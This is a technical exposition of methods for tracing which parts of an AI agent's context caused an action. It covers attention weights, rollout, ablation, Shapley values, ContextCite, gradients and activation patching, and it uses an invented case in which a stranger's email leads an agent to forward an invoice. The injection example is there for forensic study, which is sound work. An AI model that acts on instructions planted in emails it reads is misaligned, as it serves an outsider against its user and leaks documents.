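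Some sinks may also contain useful information. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to detect false answers from how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors. They caution that this association does not show that the sinks cause the errors. It is still a reason to prefer multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector over excluding a list of positions, since the product shrinks sinks with short value vectors but keeps those with long ones visible.

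### Which way the vector points

Length has no direction, so the correction cannot distinguish a vector that favours forwarding from one of the same length that opposes it. To do so we need the model's last step, which scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of the final vector with a learned vector $u$ for that token. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. The direct push of position $j$ towards "forward" and away from some alternative is therefore

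$$c_j = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot(u_{\text{forward}} - u_{\text{other}}),$$

apart from a rescaling of the final vector that affects all positions alike. If the stranger's email raises both scores by 2, the odds stay as they were. If it raises the score of "forward" by 2 and the alternative's by 1, the odds of forwarding rise by a factor of about 2.7.

The investigator has to specify what the agent could have done instead, because the explanation can depend on that alternative. The user's request may explain why the agent called any tool at all, while the email explains why it chose forwarding over archiving. A single heat map of attention weights cannot separate these two explanations.

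This measure works best for heads in the last few layers, because it ignores what later layers do to the vector. In the invented example, the email's contribution has a length of 0.60, and only a tenth of that points towards "forward". Nearly all the rest lies at right angles to that direction, so it has no direct effect on the word, but later heads and feedforward blocks can still use it. It might encode the stranger's address, or the fact that someone has asked for a document. A later block could turn that information into a strong push towards forwarding, so a small direct push doesn't rule out the email as a cause.

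### What a deep position contains

Each layer also mixes information across positions, so in later layers a weight on the email's positions is partly a weight on other text. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT by measuring how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input token. The median share of that sensitivity due to the position's own token was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after six and 10.7% after the last of the twelve. That token usually remained the largest single contributor, but at 30% of positions in the last two layers another token contributed more.

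Even so, a simple learned transformation could identify the original token at 93% of positions in the last layer. A highlighted word is therefore a fair label for its position, though it leaves out much of what is stored there.

In an agent's model, each position can draw only on earlier text. The user's request came before the stranger's email, so attention to the request can't retrieve anything from the email. Positions in the email can hold information from the request, so attention to the email may partly be retrieving the request. Attention to the agent's own later notes could be retrieving almost anything from the text before them.

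Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout, which follows the weights back through the layers to the original tokens. It averages the heads in each layer $\ell$ to get one matrix of weights $\bar A^{(\ell)}$. It assumes that the heads' output counts exactly as much as the vector already in the residual stream. It then multiplies the layers together:

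$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves each position as it was. Entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$.

A small example with two layers and three positions shows how this works. The positions are the user's request, the stranger's email and the point where the agent chooses a tool. The numbers are again invented.

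- In layer 1, the email gives 0.8 of its attention to the request and 0.2 to itself. The choosing position gives 0.2 to the request, 0.2 to the email and 0.6 to itself.
- In layer 2, the choosing position gives 0.1 to the request, 0.8 to the email and 0.1 to itself.

Looking only at layer 2, the email beats the request by eight to one. After averaging with the identity matrix, the layer 1 shares become 0.4 and 0.6 for the email position, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the choosing position. The request, which can attend only to itself, keeps a share of 1. The choosing position's shares in layer 2 become 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. Adding up every path back to each source gives

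$$\text{request} = 0.05(1) + 0.40(0.4) + 0.55(0.1) = 0.265,$$

$$\text{email} = 0.40(0.6) + 0.55(0.1) = 0.295.$$

The remaining 0.44 stays with the choosing position. The two sources are now nearly equal, because much of what the agent took from the email position had come from the request.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the results with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. They also tested rollout on DistilBERT, a pretrained model adapted to judge the sentiment of film reviews, but compared the attention scores with the model's sensitivity to small input changes. The correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout,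 so neither was very useful.

Rollout also has a serious problem with models like those in agents, as Abnar and Zuidema themselves pointed out. Early tokens lie on more paths than late ones, so rollout tends to give them higher scores. A sink makes this bias much worse. If every later position gives 0.7 of its attention to the start token, rollout moves 0.35 of each position's remaining share to that token in every layer, and none of it returns. After ten layers the start token holds $1 - 0.65^{10}$, or about 98.7%, of the total. Rollout attributes nearly everything to a sink that contributes little because it multiplies attention weights and ignores the length of the value vectors.

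*AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout, tested on a model that generates text, had a mean average precision of 23.1 out of 100 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. AtMan's method, which manipulates the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, reached 73.7. On images, rollout concentrated its scores on the last two patches, possibly because positions can attend only backwards.

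Rollout also doesn't show whether a piece of text pushed the model towards an action or away from it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images, notes that the scores are the same whichever class the model favours. An investigator would similarly get identical scores for "why forward?" and "why not archive?". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical treatment, uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to the model's internal vectors. Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow that could pass through. It is impractical for an agent's history because the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the context multiplies the work by sixteen.

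### Routes that the weights leave out

Information can reach a position before the head under inspection runs. Suppose a head in layer 5 copies the gist of the stranger's email to the position where the agent will choose its tool. The residual stream then carries that gist through the later layers without any further attention to the email. A record of only the last few layers would show no attention to the email, even if the gist determined the choice.

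Feedforward blocks can then use that information in ways that can't be seen in the attention weights. A block might respond only when two facts are both present, for example that somebody wants the invoice and that the user has asked the agent to deal with the inbox. Neither fact alone would push towards forwarding, so there would be no correct way to divide the influence between their two sources. Feedforward blocks can also change the attention pattern. The late-forming sinks that Wong and colleagues studied arise because particular feedforward blocks in the middle layers turn the representations of certain tokens towards the same direction as the start token's.

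A position's value vector does not affect its attention weight. Zhang, Martin and colleagues showed this by giving eight random patches in each image the text sink's key without changing the patches' content. Those patches then received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. A source can also act through the query, by changing it so that other text receives the attention.

Because the weights must sum to 1, a source can also affect the result by taking attention away from others. In the one-head example, the head's total push towards "forward" is 0.035 + 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.455. If we delete the start token and keep the other queries, keys and values fixed, the remaining weights rise to 0.67 for the email and 0.33 for the request, and the total push rises to 1.40. The start token contributed almost nothing of its own, but its presence reduced the total push to about a third of what it would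 have been.

Deleting the email instead raises the push toward forwarding from 0.455 to about 0.49. The email's own contribution was positive, but it took attention away from the request, which pushes harder. Within this head, the email therefore made forwarding slightly less likely. Corrections for length and direction don't capture this effect because they hold the attention weights fixed, while deleting the email changes them.

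Real models show the same effect. Fesser and colleagues found that setting the vector of a do-nothing sink to zero had little effect on the image model, but blocking attention to the sink was substantially more disruptive because the weight then had to go to other tokens. Wang found that language models depend on their short vectors staying short. In the standard 350-million-parameter model, the shortest quarter of value vectors received 46% of the attention. Adding stray content to the shortest quarter in the 124-million-parameter model raised its prediction error by 0.11 nats (a unit of log probability) when the added vectors were 0.4 times the median length, and by 2.63 nats when they were 0.8 times that length.

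### Different weights, same output

A head's output does not always depend on how it divides its attention. Say the user's request and the stranger's email have the same value vector $v$ at the positions where a head is reading. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, these two positions contribute

$$0.5v + 0.1v = 0.6v.$$

Swapping the weights leaves the contribution at $0.6v$, so everything later in the model is unchanged, even though the attention record now points to the stranger instead of the user. Exactly equal value vectors do occur, because many current models apply position information only to queries and keys. In the first layer of these models, the word "invoice" has the same value vector wherever it appears.

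A head's attention weights can change without changing its output even when no two value vectors are equal. If each value vector has $d$ numbers and the text has $n$ tokens, with $n$ well above $d$, some value vectors must be combinations of others. Brunner and colleagues proved that there are then at least $n - d - 1$ independent ways to shift the weights without changing the output, with the weights still positive and summing to 1. For 2,048 tokens and vectors of 128 numbers, that is at least 1,919 ways. Other researchers had searched for alternative weights by experiment in 2019, which led to a dispute over whether attention can explain a model's output at all.

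The proof covers only the step where the head adds up value vectors. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) argues that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. Queries and keys also have a limited number of dimensions, which rules out many of the alternatives. The paper concludes that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggested, though they can still be non-unique.

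The record of an action shows exactly which attention weights the model used. In the example with equal vectors, it correctly shows that the head drew mainly on the user's copy of the word. But this is poor evidence of that copy's influence, because the head would have produced the same output if it had drawn mainly on the stranger's copy.

Brunner and colleagues' remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that does not affect the head's output. In the example, it replaces 0.5 and 0.1 with 0.3 and 0.3, so the two copies count as equally responsible. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, and effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens. The two diverged as texts grew longer. Effective attention also removed the peak on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues later found from vector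 lengths.

Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they aren't shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that produces unique weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1. Both methods work on one head at a time. They discard weight that has no effect on that head's output, but they keep weight that changes the output in ways later layers don't use.

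## Measuring influence directly with gradients, ablation and patching

Even a corrected attention record leaves out what later layers do with the information. Someone who has the model can measure influence without using attention, by changing something and checking whether the forwarding call becomes less likely. Ablation removes a piece of text, gradients estimate the effect of a very small change to it, and activation patching overwrites a value inside the model.

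In all of these methods, the investigator feeds the model the context followed by the recorded tool call and reads off the probability of each token in the call, so the model doesn't have to generate anything new. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole call. The basic unit of compute is one forward pass through the model.

### Removing text

Leave-one-out ablation deletes one source at a time and measures the resulting fall in log probability, which is the source's influence score $I(s)$. *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that this requires one forward pass per source, plus one for the full context. An inbox with ten messages therefore needs 11 passes. A 50,000-token context might contain 2,500 sentences, and scoring each one would take 2,501 passes over a long text.

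In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that may need less compute. It estimates every leave-one-out score to a chosen accuracy, with a number of model evaluations that does not grow with the length of the text. The proof requires the model's output to change smoothly as parts of the text fade out, and each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary pass because it also computes derivatives. They have tried the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.

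Leave-one-out has almost no random error, since the same tokens give nearly the same probabilities every time. Its main weakness is that deletion can leave a text unlike anything the model normally reads. If the investigator deletes the stranger's email, the transcript shows the agent opening a message, getting nothing back, and then writing "next, send the invoice" for no visible reason. The probability of forwarding might fall because the transcript no longer makes sense. It might also stay high because the agent's note still contains the instruction. The only way to avoid this second problem is to replay the step so that the agent writes its notes again without the email.

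A placeholder such as "[message unavailable]" keeps the transcript in order, but it is also part of the model's input. Removing unrelated text of the same size is a useful check. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Fact, Many Places* with models that answer questions about long reports and financial filings. Covering random lines changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of previously correct answers. If deleting an email had an effect of that size, that would be weak evidence that the email's content mattered.

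### Two emails with the same instruction

Leave-one-out also fails when either of two sources would be enough to cause the action, as with the standing instructions and the bookkeeper's email. For example, two emails in the inbox might both ask the agent to forward the invoice.

| Emails in the context | Probability of forwarding |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

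Deleting either email alone lowers the probability by 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.85. Leave-one-out gives each email a score of 0.02 (in plain probabilities, for simplicity), so it would rank a newsletter whose removal lowered the probability by 0.03 above both emails.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case better. Imagine adding the sources to the context one at a time, in every possible order. A source's Shapley value is the average amount by which the probability rises when that source arrives:

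$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[p(T \cup \{i\}) - p(T)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ sources and $p(T)$ is the probability of the call when only the sources in $T$ are present. With two emails there are two orders. Whichever email arrives first raises the probability by 0.83, and the other adds 0.02, so each gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.83 + 0.02) = 0.425.$$

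The two values add up to 0.85, the whole effect.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a run for every combination of sources. Two emails need four runs, but 20 sources need more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of them. Sampling some of the orders in which sources are added requires fewer runs but introduces sampling error. Many of the combinations also leave the model with hardly any context, which makes the problem of unnatural text worse.

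ContextCite offers a compromise. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets of the sources and fit a simple model to the results:

1. Draw a random list $v$ of ones and zeros, one for each source, and delete the sources marked zero.
2. Run the model and record $f(v)$, the probability of the original output.
3. Repeat $m$ times, then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

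$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)} - b - w\cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j| .$$

The weight $w_j$ is the attribution score of source $j$. The final term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. Only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement, so this penalty can let the method use fewer runs than there are sources. One ContextCite example uses 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 99 passes. In tests with prompt injections planted in the text, ContextCite ranked the injected passage as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

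The fitted model is linear, however, so it cannot represent "either email is enough". When fitted to all four rows of the invented table without the penalty, it correctly gives both emails the same large weight. But it predicts that deleting one email would cut the probability of forwarding from 0.97 to 0.69, when the true change is from 0.90 to 0.88.

Redundancy of this kind is common in real documents. Yuan and colleagues found that for 19.5% of the questions in their main test sample, the document repeated a fact needed for the answer outside the passage that the benchmark lists as the source. They then tested questions that had such a copy and that the models answered correctly. In 41% to 56% of these cases, depending on the model, the model still answered correctly when they covered the listed passage but not when they covered every copy. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per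 model, and the questions were chosen partly because they had copies.

When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the same material, it divided the credit among the copies. The listed passage received about a third of the score it got without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. An instruction repeated across an inbox could fall in the ranking in the same way.

The practical remedy is to find the copies and delete them together. When a model searched for passages that state the same fact, covering the passages it found had 78% of the effect of covering every copy marked in advance. Deletion still cannot show which copy the model used, because deleting one email, the other or both would give the same results whichever one the agent had relied on. The attention record at least describes the original run, with both emails in place.

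### Very small changes

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. Here the output is the probability of the call, and the inputs are the token embeddings, the vectors $x_j$ that represent each token at the start of the model. One forward pass computes the probability, and one backward pass works back from it to the gradient for every token, however many sources there are. The backward pass needs extra memory for the intermediate values.

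The simplest attribution score is the size of the gradient, summed over a source's tokens. It measures sensitivity without saying whether the source favoured the call or opposed it. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a signed score,

$$x_j \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(a \mid H)}{\partial x_j},$$

which estimates how much the log probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the rate of change stayed constant all the way.

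A gradient score fails to measure an input's influence when the output is saturated, meaning that it has levelled off. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates this with the function $F(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input's gradient score is zero even though the output depended on it completely.

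Gradients also shrink when an agent is nearly certain. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to that token's own score is $1 - p$, so at a probability of 0.999, every source's gradient shrinks a thousandfold in that last step. This affects all sources equally, and measuring the difference between two tokens' scores avoids it. Saturation deeper in the model is a bigger problem because it can hide one source and not another. In the two-email example, the probability barely changes as long as either email is intact, so gradients taken with both present would probably be small for both, as the leave-one-out scores were.

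Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral starting point, or baseline, $x'$ to the real input $x$. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) gives the formula for one input coordinate $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is correct. In general, the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If blanking out both emails had the same effect as deleting them, their integrated gradients scores would sum to 0.85, as their Shapley values do.

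The method requires one backward pass for each step along the path, typically 50 in total. The result also depends on the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, suggests a vector of zeros for text. Most points between that vector and a real word's vector don't correspond to any word, so here too the model has to process input that did not occur in training.

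Relevance propagation starts from one number at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input token has a share. In its strict form the shares at each layer sum to the original number, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. If $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of unit $j$'s relevance that goes back to unit $i$ in the layer below, then

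$$R_j = \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Each kind of layer has its own rule for the split. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that the procedure can be written as the input multiplied by a gradient, with the usual gradient rules altered at the nonlinear steps. The procedure therefore takes only one backward pass.

Relevance propagation takes so little computation that it is practical for an agent's long context. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied a version of it to failures on GAIA2, a test of AI agents where the input averaged about 12,400 tokens. To investigate why the model preferred a wrong token to a specific better one, they started the propagation from the difference between the two tokens' scores. The better token had to put the agent back on a correct path, and only 17% of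 the 300 agent failures yielded a usable pair. The method gave informative results for some failures but not others, and an investigator has no obvious way to tell in advance whether it will be informative for a given action.

### Swapping values inside the model

Ablation and gradients can show that the stranger's email influenced the call. Activation patching tests which parts of the model carried that influence. It needs two texts that differ as little as possible. In an invented version of the invoice case, the original email reads "please forward the invoice" and the altered one reads "please archive the invoice".

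The investigator runs the model on both the original and altered texts and saves the internal values. They then run the original text again, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the altered text. The model recomputes everything after that head as usual. The HydraHead study by Tan and colleagues, which used patching to find important heads, measures the effect as a change in the difference between two tokens' scores. Suppose the score for "forward" is 3.0 points higher than the score for "archive" in the original run and 2.0 points lower in the altered one. If replacing one head's output reduces the difference from 3.0 to 1.5, that head accounts for 1.5 of the 5.0 points between the two runs.

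Patching has an advantage over setting values to zero, because each swapped-in value is one the model produced for a sensible text. But the result depends on how the text is altered. Changing "forward" to "archive" tests for the requested action, while changing the sender's address would test for something else and might pick out different heads. Tan, Zhang and colleagues note that a suitable pair of texts is often hard to construct for a real failure.

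Patching also takes one run per component, so testing 1,024 heads needs 1,024 runs, plus the two runs that supply the values. Path patching, which swaps only what one head sends to another, multiplies the number of possible tests.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient. Let $M$ be the measured score difference, $a$ a component's value in the original run and $a + \delta$ its value in the altered run. Activation patching measures the exact effect $\Delta$, and attribution patching estimates it as $\hat\Delta$:

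$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

One backward pass gives the estimate for every component. The largest part of the error is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the component's value and $H$ describes how the gradient changes as that value moves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this curvature comes mostly from the layers after the component, so the component's own behaviour is little help in predicting the error. Adding this term to the estimate takes one more backward pass for each component.

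The error measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the full range of true effects. The three test tasks were working out which of two named people receives something, continuing a date range with a later year, and completing a factual statement.

| Model | Task | Error of attribution patching | Error with added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Later year | 7.4% | 0.6% |
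| Llama-3.1-8B | Later year | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Named person | 19.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fact | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fact | 60.8% | 57.0% |
| Pythia-410M | Named person | 22.3% | 47.5% |

The added term helps a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In the last row it makes the estimate worse, because the swap is too large a change for the approximation. Errors of this size can hide an important component. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

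Saturation is again part of the problem, because when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in a query or key barely changes the attention weights, although a full swap might change them completely. *AtP* (2024) therefore recomputes the weights exactly for each swapped query or key and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model.

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging check, on a much larger model. It compared attribution patching with full activation patching across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, on a task of completing abstract patterns. The Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the effects, was 0.983, while the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings, was 0.60. A few large effects dominate the Pearson figure, whereas the Spearman figure gives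 equal weight to thousands of heads, many of which probably do almost nothing and fall in a nearly arbitrary order. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150. In this model, attribution patching was therefore good at finding the important heads but much less reliable at ranking the rest.

That result doesn't carry over to every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. Earlier, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution patching explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects.

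Pinier and colleagues also averaged each head's effect over many prompts, but an investigator has only one recorded action. For this case, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) suggest testing a small sample of components exactly in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On a single prompt, the estimates for most components tend to err in the same direction, so the sample's median error can be used to correct the estimates for untested components. The remaining computing time goes to exact tests of the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to test the components with the largest estimates. The gain is modest, and an investigator who intends to rely on a particular head should still patch that head exactly.

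### Grading an attribution

Two scores are in common use for comparing attribution methods, and researchers apply them to attention weights as well. Both treat the effect of removing text as the truth. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ sources that a method ranks highest and measures how far the log probability of the output falls:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus \{\text{top } k \text{ sources}\}).$$

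A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. The linear datamodeling score tests the whole set of scores. It removes random subsets of sources, predicts each result by adding up the remaining sources' scores, and takes the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means the predictions ranked every subset correctly.

The two-email example shows how each metric can mislead. A method that correctly ranks one of the emails as the top source gets a top-1 drop of $\log(0.90/0.88)$, or about 0.02, which looks like failure. Removing both emails gives a top-2 drop of $\log(0.90/0.05)$, or about 2.9. The linear datamodeling score depends only on order. Shapley values of 0.425 each and leave-one-out scores of 0.02 each both rank "both emails" above "one email" above "neither", so both earn a perfect 1. Yet the leave-one-out scores imply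 removing both emails would lower the probability by 0.04, when it actually falls by 0.85.

The scores also favour methods that resemble them. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out picks the source whose removal has the largest effect. ContextCite is fitted to random removals, and the linear datamodeling score tests its predictions on other random removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat gradient sizes on both scores in their tests on question answering and news summaries. That is good evidence that ContextCite predicts the effects of deletion, though those effects may not be what an investigator most wants to know.

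### Why no method settles the matter

These methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Leave-one-out tests whether the agent would still have acted if this email alone were removed. Shapley values measure how much the email adds on average across many contexts that the agent never saw. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the real context, and patching compares the real text with an alternative that someone had to choose. An email can therefore be unnecessary by one test and important by another, even when both measurements are correct.

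Patching or ablating components has the same problem with redundancy as deleting text. If two heads both copy the stranger's address, disabling only one may change nothing. Pinier and colleagues warn that removing heads may have little effect simply because other heads do the same work.

Even when several methods pick out the same source, their agreement may mean little. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small as it read sentences from film reviews (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*). They used a sparse autoencoder to break the values at one layer into thousands of separate features, and trained a small classifier to judge from those features whether a review was favourable. They then scored 116 features by their importance to the classifier, using three methods: integrated gradients, gradient times input, and SHAP, which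 approximates Shapley values.

The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The methods' scores correlated with the size of that shift at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of them reliably predicted its direction.

Some of this gap may come from the design, because the methods explained the classifier while the interventions measured the language model. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task. But it shows that methods can agree for reasons unrelated to causes. When the classifier was linear, the formulas for all three methods reduced to the same expression, so their results had to agree. If two gradient methods both highlight the stranger's email, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.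 Deleting the email and rerunning the agent would add more evidence than a third gradient method.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that the methods were much better at detecting added text than deleted text. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP scores distinguished the changed features from the others with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, even though GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. This matters for agents whose software trims old text. If the agent forwarded the invoice because the line "never send documents to outside addresses" had dropped out of its context, no method that scores the remaining text can highlight that line.

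## The 2019 dispute over whether attention is explanation

In 2019, researchers used deletion, gradients and altered weights to test whether attention explains a model's output. Part of their dispute is now out of date because they tested small text classifiers, most of them built on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. An investigator in the invoice case has to separate the arguments that apply to attention in general from those that depended on recurrent networks.

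A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The typical model in the dispute, a bidirectional LSTM, does this in both directions, so the vector $h_t$ at each word can reflect the entire text. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight $\alpha_t$, and the model classifies the text from the weighted sum:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr),$$

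where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Each text has only one set of weights, and only this short final step comes after it, so a heat map of the weights looked like a natural explanation.

### Two tests that attention mostly failed

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explained predictions, words with high weights should also score high on other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

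For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, then compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ pairs of words are in the same order in two rankings of $n$ words, and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Each range in the table covers the two classes the model had to tell apart.

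| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

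The averaging model in the last column has the same kind of attention layer but no recurrent network, so each vector represents only its own word. Attention agreed with gradients much better in this model. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the weaker agreement elsewhere, because it mixes the words together before the attention layer assigns its weights.

For the second test, they kept the trained model and its vectors but changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Moving the attention to "was" left the probability at 0.01, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the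 maximum possible.

Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights for these records often changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis and the model has to attend to them.

### Deleting until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the final step. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers.

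In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the model's decision. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then repeated the process in order of gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each attention weight. The better ranking changes the decision after fewer removals.

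They ran this test on 16 models that mixed information between words, using either a recurrent network or a convolutional one, which combines only neighbouring words. In all 16, the gradient order won at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order. The attention order still often beat a random order, so attention carried some information about importance. In models that did not mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

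### Weights that a trained model would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and chose new ones for each text separately. For an average IMDB review, which has 179 words, they could adjust 179 weights while holding only one output steady. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that weights no trained model would produce reveal little about a model's actual weights.

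They proposed four tests. One trains the model with equal weights on every word, to check whether the task needs attention at all. On 20 Newsgroups, the task with the worst correlations in the table above, this lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934. The model hardly needed attention for this task, so the low correlations are weak evidence about models that do need it.

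In another test, the same model was trained eight times from different random starting values to measure how much these alone change the attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely on hospital records without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those records was less impressive than it had seemed.

The remaining two tests work together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible. Its loss function was

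$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, this model has far less freedom than a separate search for each text. They then used attention weights from different models as fixed guides for a simple classifier that sees each word on its own. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this classifier too.

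| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

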